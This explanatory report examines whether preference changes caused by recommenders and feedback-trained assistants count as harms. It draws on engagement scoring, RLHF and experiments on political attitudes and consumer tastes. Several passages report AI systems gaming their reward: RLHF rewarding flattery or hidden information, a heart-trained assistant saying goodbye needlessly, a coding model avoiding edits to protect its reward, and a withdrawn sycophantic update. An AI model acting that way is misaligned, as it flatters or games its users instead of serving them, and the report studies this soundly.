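# Should preference changes caused by recommenders count as harms when AI is trained on user feedback?

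## How feeds and assistants learn from people they influence

Recommender systems choose and order the posts, videos and products that people see online. AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions and hold conversations. The companies that run these products train them partly on user feedback, such as clicks, watch time, likes and thumbs-up ratings on answers. Using the products can also change people's tastes, opinions and habits. An induced preference shift is a change in what a person wants that would not have happened, or would have taken a different form, without the system. Training adjusts a system to raise a score, so whoever designs the score has to decide, if only by default, whether such a shift raises it, lowers it or has no effect. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether a shift should ever lower the score, as a harm would.

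### From a prediction to a retrained model

Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, describes how Facebook selects short videos for a user. The system first gathers candidates, including videos that resemble ones the user has recently interacted with. A lightweight model narrows these to roughly 10 to 100. Other models then predict how long the user would watch each video, whether they would like, skip or hide it, and whether they would go on to another. The system computes a relevance score from these predictions and sorts the videos by it. Meta also lists the main inputs to each prediction, and every list includes the user's own recent likes, views, shares and comments.

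For the social network X the arithmetic is public. Its engineers released the code of the "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land reported. According to X (2026), a model estimates the probability of 15 actions that a user might take on a post, among them liking it, replying, blocking the author and reporting it. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

A post's score gives positive weight to likes, reposts and shares, and negative weight to blocks, mutes and reports. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a reply and 0.1% of a block scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25. A more argumentative post, with chances of 5%, 6% and 0.4%, scores 0.05 + 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.45 and ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to block its author. The score is based on measured behaviour of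 this sort, called engagement, and doesn't account for what the user will want next month.

Next the service logs the response, using a cruder measure than the word "liking" suggests. *RECAP* (2026) describes a short-video service that counts a view as effective if playback lasts more than seven seconds or reaches the end. A video that appeared in the feed but fell short of that mark counts as a negative. *UniFormer* (2026) reports more than 50 billion interaction records a day from a platform with over 400 million daily users, or roughly 125 records per user.

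Engineers then retrain the model on these records. *TAGR* (2026) describes an advertising system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that trains continually on small batches of new logs and periodically sends the updated parameters to the machines that serve users. Retraining completes a feedback loop, which *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) defines as a process in which users' choices shape the data that train the recommender, and the trained recommender influences their next choices.

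*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the feedback loop mathematically. A function R(u, i, t) estimates the relevance of item i to user u at time t, and the recommender shows the k items with the highest values. The user picks one of these or finds something independently, and the model later retrains on these choices. The independent finds matter because users can't click on a video in the feed if the feed never shows it. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* simulates an online shop. The loop concentrated purchases on a small set of items under most recommenders, but only some recommenders made users' purchases more alike. Both findings are about simulated purchases, which can change without any change in what the buyer wants.

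### Annotators and users

An assistant starts as a language model that predicts text. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), during reinforcement learning the model writes answers to a prompt, the company rates them with several reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated answers more likely.

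When the ratings derive from human judgements, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can rate every answer by hand, so developers train a reward model to predict the ratings. In the usual version annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model assigns each answer a number r, and training fits these numbers so that

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

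If the reward model scores response A one point above response B, it predicts a 73% chance that the annotator picks A. Once the reward model is trained, the assistant trains on its scores instead of the annotators' choices.

Developers pay annotators to rate outputs, usually under written guidelines. Answers can mislead annotators, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF may reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information if annotators prefer answers that use them. But an annotator typically judges an answer and moves on to the next, without having used the assistant for months.

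When an assistant is trained on user feedback, its users supply the score instead of expert annotators. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained candidate models for Meta's assistant on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users give to messages. They reasonably objected that experts following a rulebook may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. Because only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, they assembled a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict the chance that a message would receive one. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. A new user whose first-day rate of Love reactions was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

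The researchers then combined this reward model with two others, for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the assistant on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Raising the weight on hearts from zero to 0.1 increased the rate of hearts by 9.7% and reduced helpfulness by 4%. Raising it to 0.3 increased the rate of hearts by 28% and reduced helpfulness by 16%. The tone grew more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The version with the highest weight on hearts also began saying goodbye for no reason, because users often leave a heart at the end of a chat. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. These results are evidence that the model moved towards its users' reactions, but Han and colleagues did not measure whether the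 users' tastes changed as well.

The time between a user's reaction and a new model trained on it can be very short. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and ships a new version as often as every five hours. They argue that people with work to finish are hard to fool, which is plausible for code because users can check whether a program runs. Even so, the model at one point learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making edits that might have lowered its reward. Companionship has no comparable test. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its reward signals in an April 2025 update that it withdrew within days.

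User feedback creates a tighter feedback loop than annotator ratings because users have already been talking to the assistant. Someone who leaves a heart in their sixth month of use has spent five months with earlier versions. If those conversations made that person fonder of cheerful reassurance, the heart reflects that change, and the next version earns more reward for reassurance. Feeds have the same loop, since the watch time used to score today's ranking comes from viewers whom earlier rankings have already influenced.

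### What "preference" can mean

Engineers who say that a system learns preferences usually mean a quantity they infer from choices. Economists call this revealed preference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace the assumption through both RLHF and recommender research. A common model holds that people choose an option c with a probability that grows with its expected utility U:

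P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

The number β describes how reliably people choose what is best by their own standards. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always take the best option. Choices reveal only the product of β and the utilities U, so the predicted behaviour stays the same if U is doubled and β is halved. It also stays the same if both change sign, which means that a person who reliably acts against their own interests produces the same data as someone with the opposite interests who reliably serves them. An engineer needs an assumption from outside the data to tell the two apart.

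A stated attitude is what people report when asked. According to Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), some of the company's predictions draw on surveys. In October 2026, Facebook also began letting users describe their interests in their own words. But people may not report honestly, and the wording of a question can sway them, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022).

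A person can crave something and want the craving to go away. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, use the phrase "guilty pleasure" for something a person likes but wishes they didn't. That wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences.

A considered value is something a person would stand by after reflection and could give reasons for. Franklin and colleagues argue against treating considered values as the true preferences and the rest as noise, because some people feel most themselves in the emotional parts of their lives, and because a faint wish to be different should not automatically override a strong liking.

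Logs of user behavior don't distinguish between different meanings of "preference". Trattner (2026) observes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that a person may finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear, or to check whether it is true, and watch time alone cannot reliably separate these reasons. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. Researchers also use "preference" to include beliefs, which is why studies of political opinion are relevant to a question about preferences.

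### Two viewers with the same log

In an invented example, two people use the same video feed for six months. Both begin with mostly cooking videos and a little of one other genre.

| | At the start | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 60% | 20% |
| The other genre | 10% | 55% |
| Everything else | 30% | 25% |
| Watch time per day | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |

The other genre is opera for one viewer and gambling streams for the second. Their logs are identical except for the genre's label, and engagement rose by half in both.

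Some of the change seen in these people may have causes other than the feed, such as a friend with season tickets or a betting advertisement at a football match. The baseline for judging the feed's effect is therefore how their preferences would have developed without it. If the genre would have reached 15% of viewing anyway, the feed caused 40 of the 45 points. But viewing can change without preferences changing, because the feed controls what is on offer. The opera viewer, for example, may have loved opera all along and never come across it. Ashton and Franklin warn that when a system keeps retraining, it becomes hard to know whether it has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Random assignment helps, as in the experiment on X's feed and political attitudes, provided that researchers also measure wants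 and opinions outside the feed.

Higher engagement after a preference change does not by itself show that training rewarded the change. Suppose each viewer would have kept watching cooking videos for 40 minutes a day. Pushing the new genre lowers viewing to 30 minutes a day for the first 30 days, while the viewer gets used to it, and raises it to 60 minutes a day from then on. The push loses 300 minutes over the first 30 days but gains a net 2,700 over 180 days. A training objective that counts all 180 days therefore contains an influence incentive, meaning that the best-scoring behaviour changes the viewer's preferences compared with the system doing nothing. If the objective counts only the first 30 days, not pushing the new genre scores better. If the new genre had held attention better from the first day, even a system that counts only the next video would have drifted towards it.

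None of this establishes whether the change was bad. A harm leaves someone worse off and a wrong mistreats them, and either can occur without the other. The gambling viewer may have lost savings and sleep because of a feed that disclosed everything it did. The opera viewer may be happier and still have been wronged if the feed influenced them in ways they could not notice and would have refused. The log doesn't record savings, sleep or what viewers would have refused. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about formal models, where attaching a different story to the same mathematics can make objectionable influence look desirable.

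Even if the gambling viewer was harmed, it does not follow that the training objective should penalise preference shifts. The simplest penalty would be proportional to the size of the shift. Because the two viewers' shifts are the same size, a penalty large enough to keep one away from gambling would also keep the other away from opera. The company could instead exclude gambling streams by rule, or ask viewers what they want to see less of. Conversely, a designer might penalise large shifts as a precaution, without proof of harm.

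One of four possible approaches is to count every induced preference change as a harm. Designers then don't have to judge people's tastes, but the opera viewer counts as harmed, and so do people who use products such as tutors and therapy chatbots in order to change.

A rule that no preference shift counts as a harm defers to the person's current preferences, which their continued viewing seems to reflect. But an engagement objective that ignores these shifts still rewards the system for causing those that increase viewing. If someone starts watching 20 more minutes a day, the system gets credit for that time even if it created the desire to watch more.

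A designer could count only illegitimate preference shifts as harms. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. Ashton and Franklin argue that separating welcome shifts from unwelcome ones requires learning users' meta-preferences, their preferences about what to prefer. At first sight, this approach fits the two viewers best. But it requires a standard of legitimacy, as well as data that an ordinary log lacks, and Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might get around the standard by changing users' meta-preferences.

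The designer could instead treat influence as a risk that the company must measure and justify before anyone calls it a harm. A 40-point shift would then prompt an inquiry into both the opera feed and the gambling feed, which could clear the first and stop the second. The drawback is that somebody has to decide how large a shift requires an explanation and who judges whether the explanation is good enough.

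## Political attitudes: the X feed experiment and the null results from Meta and YouTube

In 2023 X let users choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. On the "For you" tab, an algorithm reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user did not follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used that choice to test, without X's cooperation, whether the algorithm changes political attitudes.

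The researchers worked with the polling firm YouGov to recruit US adults who used X at least several times a month. After participants answered a survey in July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds with equal probability. They paid participants $2.50 to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks and answer a second survey, which 4,965 people completed.

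Before the experiment, 76% of these people had used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% the chronological one. The draw therefore created two experiments, each comparing people who switched feeds with people who kept the one they had. One tested turning the algorithm on, among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, and the other tested turning it off, among the 3,759 who had used the algorithmic feed.

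About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and data from a browser extension that some of them installed gave a figure of 89%. The main results are intention-to-treat estimates, which compare people by the feed they were randomly assigned, whether or not they used it. Excluding people who ignored their assignment could bias the comparison, because they may differ politically from people who followed it. Including them usually makes the estimated effect slightly smaller, though here the estimates for people who complied were very similar.

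### Switching the algorithm on and off

| Outcome | Effect of switching on (95% confidence interval) | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 points (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 points |
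| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 points |
| Combined index of all policy and news questions (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 standard deviations |

All four effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off is. The combined index deserves the most weight because it pools every question about policy and current events, which guards against selecting only the answers that happened to move. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small for any one person, equivalent to moving from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution of opinion to about the 55th percentile. The intervals are wide, and several nearly reach zero, because only 1,206 people contributed to these estimates.

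Neither switch had a detectable effect on party identification or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. Nor did either switch detectably change wellbeing, which the team had named in the title of its preregistration, *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes* (2023). The changes in opinion seem to have come mostly from Republicans and Independents, but Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to test subgroup differences reliably.

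A small sample can't explain the null result for switching off, since that group was three times as large. If switching off had fully undone the effect of switching on, the combined index would have fallen by about 0.12. The published estimate and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a fall of that size.

### Followed accounts as a source of persistence

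Gauthier and colleagues begin their proposed explanation with what the algorithm showed users. Their browser extension captured the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the liberal share rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The mix of accounts differed more. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 21.5% and 27.3%.

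Some users then followed the accounts they had seen. Among participants who shared their X handles, 11.7% of those who had switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account by the end, against 8.0% of those who had left it off. The chronological feed consists of followed accounts, so following an account changes that feed too. After the experiment, conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological tab was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm.

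People who switched the algorithm off, by contrast, showed no detectable change in the kinds of accounts they followed. If the algorithm had led them to follow an activist a year earlier, that activist's posts would still appear in their chronological feed, which would explain why their opinions didn't change.

The evidence that the effects persist is indirect, however. Nature Asia states in its summary that they endure after algorithmic curation ends, but the researchers never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. They inferred persistence by combining results from two different groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained after the groups were reweighted to match on such traits, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed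 people choose and how they react to a new one. The researchers also did not randomise whom people followed, so following new accounts may have accompanied the change in opinion without causing it.

### What a null from switching off can show

The logic of the asymmetry holds whether or not followed accounts are the cause. Let Y(first, second) be a person's opinion after a period on one feed and then a period on another, with A for algorithmic and C for chronological. The two experiments estimate

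effect of switching on = Y(C, A) − Y(C, C)

effect of switching off = Y(A, C) − Y(A, A)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone would score 50 on a scale of conservatism without the algorithm, and that a few weeks of exposure permanently raise the score to 53. Switching the algorithm on has an effect of 53 − 50 = 3, but switching it off afterward has an effect of 53 − 53 = 0, because both groups had reached 53 before the experiment began. The algorithm's effect on its long-term users, Y(A, A) − Y(C, C), is also 3. A switching-off experiment cannot recover this effect because the algorithm has already influenced its control group, which therefore cannot supply the baseline.

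Meta and outside academics ran the largest experiments on how feeds affect political attitudes around the time of the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random sample of users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Meta could not censor the findings, and the academics had the final say over the text.

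People given the new feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less incivility and more posts from moderate friends. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced the content 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no detectable change in any of eight attitude measures. In the other experiment, Princeton SPIA reports, researchers removed reshared posts from users' feeds for three months. Political attitudes did not change, but users knew less about the news, because reshared posts came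 more often from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

All three experiments took something away from people who had already used Facebook's ranking, so they cannot show that the ranking never affected those people's opinions. They do show that these remedies did not measurably change attitudes over three months, which is useful to a company or regulator considering a chronological feed as a cure for polarization.

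Research on leaving a platform, which removes followed accounts along with the algorithm, fits the idea that those accounts keep opinions from changing. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarized. A second deactivation study, during the 2020 election, found a drop in net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance.

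### YouTube and the re-ranking of X

Lasting effects of earlier exposure are a less natural explanation for the null results from YouTube, where researchers added political slant instead of removing it. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos and real recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. They ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total.

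In three of these, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. For half of the participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The rest saw two from each side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and immediately after it.

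The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. But people clicking at random would have shifted by about 12 points, because the recommendations included more videos from one side.

Attitudes barely changed. The researchers scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and had enough participants to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. The two exceptions were both in a study of the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The fourth experiment gave 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos instead of letting them choose. Sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed at one level.

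The design could detect persuasion, since in some conditions moderates who began with a conservative video ended up more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. Liu and colleagues conclude that their results are hard to reconcile with the popular claim that YouTube radicalises people en masse. They also say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Their recommendations did not draw on each participant's own viewing history, so the experiments tested the effect of slanted recommendations rather than the personalised feedback loop of a real account.

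Rearranging people's X feeds for a week was enough to shift their feelings toward the opposing party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025. They wrote a browser extension that reordered "For you" feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as hostile.

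In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment, which consisted of three days of ordinary use followed by seven of re-ranking. For some participants, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91% compared with a control group. Their warmth towards the opposing party rose by 2.11 degrees on a 100-degree scale (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Other participants saw more hostile posts than their own control group, and their warmth fell by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly include zero. The researchers equate each shift with roughly three years of the long-run growth in partisan animosity in the United States.

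This experiment complicates the asymmetry. All participants used X's algorithmic feed, and showing them fewer hostile posts still had about as large an effect as showing them more. If exposure fixed people's feelings permanently, showing fewer should have had no effect. The two experiments on X are compatible if the supply of posts persists more than the attitude itself. Someone who switches to the chronological feed keeps seeing posts from the same activists, whereas the extension demoted hostile posts regardless of who wrote them. The comparison is loose, though, because Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while Gauthier and colleagues found their effects in views on policy and current events.

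A longer experiment supports the same conclusion. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either the platforms' ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives raised the visibility of posts likely to bridge political divides, or added reliable news. Across all five, affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap in users' warmth toward the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is tiny but statistically significant, and it appeared in people who had long used ranked feeds.

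### Other reasons the results differ

Some of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different outcomes. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Guess and colleagues found an effect on affective polarization. The main result from X is a shift to the right. If everyone moved equally far to the right, the distance between the parties would stay the same, and a measure of polarization would not detect the shift. Opinions about a current prosecution or a foreign leader may also be easier to change than party loyalty, which many people have held for decades.

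Platforms also differ. X is unusually political, and in 2023 its algorithm favoured conservative posts. An algorithm that amplified both sides equally might strengthen opinions on both sides without changing the average. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effect may depend on a platform's owner. Their data date from after Elon Musk bought X but about a year before he endorsed Trump.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the Meta experiment. The exact dates and effects of many of these changes are still not public. Meta made them to limit false claims of voter fraud, but they also altered the control feed. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% in an overlapping period. Guess and colleagues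 therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. This weakens any general conclusion about Facebook's ordinary ranking, but it isn't evidence that the ordinary ranking changes attitudes.

The evidence that switching the algorithm on matters comes from 1,206 people on one platform in one summer, and statistically significant estimates from groups of that size tend to be too large. The Meta studies had many times as many participants, which counts in their favor. A replication in which researchers switch the algorithm on for new users, and later switch it off for some of them, would be more useful than further argument about the existing data.

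Even a perfect experiment of this kind would miss some of an algorithm's influence. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that ranking can change what people post. If politicians and activists write angrier posts because the algorithm ranks them higher, people on the chronological feed see those posts too. The effect then reaches both the treatment and control groups, so comparing them doesn't detect it.

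### Information, opinions, priorities or values

The clearest effects in these experiments were on what people saw and knew. Feeds altered the mix of sources people saw, and removing reshared posts left Facebook users knowing less about the news. Switching on X's algorithm also changed users' opinions about Trump and Zelensky and which policy issues they prioritized.

The shift in priorities looks most like a change in preference, but it could also reflect a change in belief. Someone who starts to rank crime above health care may have come to care more about safety, or may have seen forty posts about crime, concluded that it was rising, and applied the same values as before. Gauthier and colleagues did not test factual knowledge, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Random assignment makes the difference between the groups good evidence of an effect, but because the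 study asked about priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second survey, it can't identify which individuals changed their minds.

There is little sign that values changed. Party identification, the closest thing to a lasting commitment in the X study, did not change. Piccardi and colleagues changed a feeling towards other people, which is neither a belief nor a policy preference, and measured it the day after the experiment ended. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, which is relevant to whether this kind of influence is legitimate.

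The X study is therefore good evidence that a recommender can change people's preferences, if "preferences" includes opinions and priorities. It provides no evidence of harm to the users themselves, since a move to the right is not a loss to the person who makes it and self-reported wellbeing did not fall.

### Engagement and the training objective

The experiment also doesn't show whether X's training rewarded the shift. Gauthier and colleagues randomised which feed people used but did not vary the algorithm's objective. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, as expected from a system that ranks by predicted engagement. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that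 the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking for attention. If the most engaging political posts in the United States in 2023 were conservative, the feed would lean that way without anyone intending it. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners.

Northwestern University (2026) reports a related experiment on the social network Bluesky, in which engagement-based ranking amplified toxic and emotional political posts. A redesigned feed reduced these posts without making the platform less enjoyable.

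Switching on X's algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but more engaging posts would raise it even if no one's politics changed. The increase therefore doesn't establish an influence incentive, which would require the shifted opinions themselves to raise engagement.

The re-ranking studies provide rough evidence on whether platforms benefit from users' hostility, and they give little support to the idea. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when they made people feel warmer or colder towards the other party. Stray and colleagues found that polarization fell slightly, while active time dropped by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X. Neither study can isolate how much a changed attitude benefits a platform, because the posts people saw changed along with their attitudes.

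## Consumer tastes: experiments with ratings, films and short videos

In a laboratory, unlike on a live feed, researchers can show two people the same sitcom and change only the rating a recommender supposedly predicted for each of them.

### False predictions

Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to rate films they had already rated. The new ratings were highly consistent with the old ones when people saw no prediction, but when they saw a "predicted" rating one point above or below their original, their new ratings tended to shift in that direction. Users could, however, detect a system that manipulated its predictions.

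These participants were remembering films they had seen before the study. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues wanted to observe opinions as people formed them (*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, 2011; later published in a journal as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, 2013). In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five stars. Most of them saw a made-up predicted rating of 1.5 or 4.5, some before the episode and some after it. Some read that the recommender was still in an early stage of development.

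| Prediction displayed | Average rating, number seen before the episode | Number seen after the episode | Number seen before, from an "early stage" system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 stars | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 stars | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
| Gap | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average. Psychologists call this pull anchoring, in which people start from a number in front of them and adjust too little. The effect depended on trust, since the gap was not statistically significant when the system sounded unreliable.

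In the second experiment, the researchers raised or lowered a working recommender's real predictions by 1.5 stars. The two groups' ratings, measured against the real predictions, were about half a star apart. In the third, 61 people rated jokes shown with predictions that the researchers had distorted by various amounts. Ratings moved 0.35 points on average for every point of distortion.

The timing result is the best evidence on whether taste changed or only the report of it. Someone who sees "4.5" after the credits cannot have enjoyed the episode more because of it, yet the number pulled those people's ratings about as strongly as it did for people who saw it before watching. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that anchoring probably happens when people formulate their answer. But with about 30 people per group, the published means and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of roughly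 −0.5 to 0.8 stars for the difference between the two gaps, so an extra effect on enjoyment could have gone undetected. The researchers also measured only immediate effects, and left open how far repeated false predictions could influence someone.

Displayed predictions can distort training even if they change only the ratings viewers report and not how much they enjoy a show. Suppose a viewer would give a show 3 stars unprompted, and the system displays a prediction of 4. If each extra point in the prediction raises the reported rating by 0.35, the viewer will report about 3.35 on average. The recorded error falls from 1 to 0.65, so the recommender looks more accurate than it is, and the next version trains on the inflated rating. An objective that rewards accurate predictions therefore also rewards the system for influencing the ratings.

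*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) extended this line of research to prices. Researchers gave songs random star ratings and asked students what they would pay for each one. According to a summary on The Lowdown Blog (2018), the students believed that the ratings reflected their own past preferences, and they could listen to samples. The Carlson School at the University of Minnesota reports that each additional star raised the price they offered by 10 to 15%. Such an offer is partly a forecast of how much the buyer will like the song, though it seems more serious than a click on a star. A buyer who thinks the system knows their taste has a reason to expect more from a five-star song, and may stop trusting the system after a few disappointments.

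### Promoted titles on Netflix

Recommenders also determine which titles people notice. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, first released in 2025, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate how much this matters at Netflix. Five of the six researchers were Netflix employees and the sixth was a paid contractor.

They randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million people each. For five weeks, each group's recommendations included more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows or films, and fewer from the others. The researchers used the resulting changes in viewing to test a statistical model of what people choose on a given day:

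appeal of a title = match with the user's tastes + bonus for being recommended + chance

They had fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users. Its predictions of which titles would gain and lose viewers correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results, which is good support for its account of short-run choices.

Zielnicki and colleagues then used the model to explain why people who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. They attribute 51.3% of the difference to selection, meaning that Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Another 6.8% is the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, and 41.9% is the additional effect on the people Netflix targets.

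Suppose an average user has a 0.1% chance of watching a title on a given day. Recommending it to that user would roughly triple the chance, to 0.3%. The published shares then imply that a targeted user would have about a 1.6% chance without the recommendation and a 3.0% chance with it. Recommendations evidently have a large effect on viewing, especially for moderately popular titles, which appeal to many people who may not find them on their own.

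These results could occur without any change in taste. The bonus applies only while a title is on the screen, so it could reflect users noticing the title or taking the recommendation as a sign of quality. The model lets tastes vary over time, but it infers them from what the user has watched, including films watched only because Netflix promoted them. The 51.3% also doesn't measure taste unaffected by Netflix, since many of these users had seen its recommendations for years. The Facebook experiments had the same problem with their baseline. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about users' welfare.

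### A sleep reminder and the feeds that followed

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) followed users for longer, in a field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform. They studied a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in 2022, the platform raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. Each user's boost ended once they had received one of the videos. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

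The campaign backfired. Use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the treated group during the campaign and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, against 2% of the control group, so the implied effect on those who received one because of the boost is far larger, which the researchers estimate at 93% of average night use. That percentage probably exaggerates the relative change, because people awake to receive a reminder at 3 a.m. use the app at night more than the average user.

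The mix of recommended videos also changed slightly, and the changes lasted. Games rose from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07% and stayed there for the next eight weeks. Celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03% to 2.06%, then fell to 2.04%. The shares of books, news and cars fell.

Luo and colleagues argue that the clip revealed an appetite that the recommender had underestimated. In their model a user's true taste for celebrity content is θ, the recommender's current estimate is m, and new data move the estimate by

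ω × (θ − m)

where ω is larger when the data are more informative. Because updating is costly, the platform changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold. Take a true taste of 0.6, an estimate of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.1. If the feed rarely includes celebrities, ω might be 0.1, the estimate moves by 0.04 and nothing happens. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2 and the feed changes for good.

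Two results fit this account. Recommendations increased most in categories that celebrity fans already tended to see. Users also became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category, whether or not it related to celebrities, which counts against the idea that the clip worked as an advertisement for celebrity content. Users did not watch more live streams, which a different system recommends.

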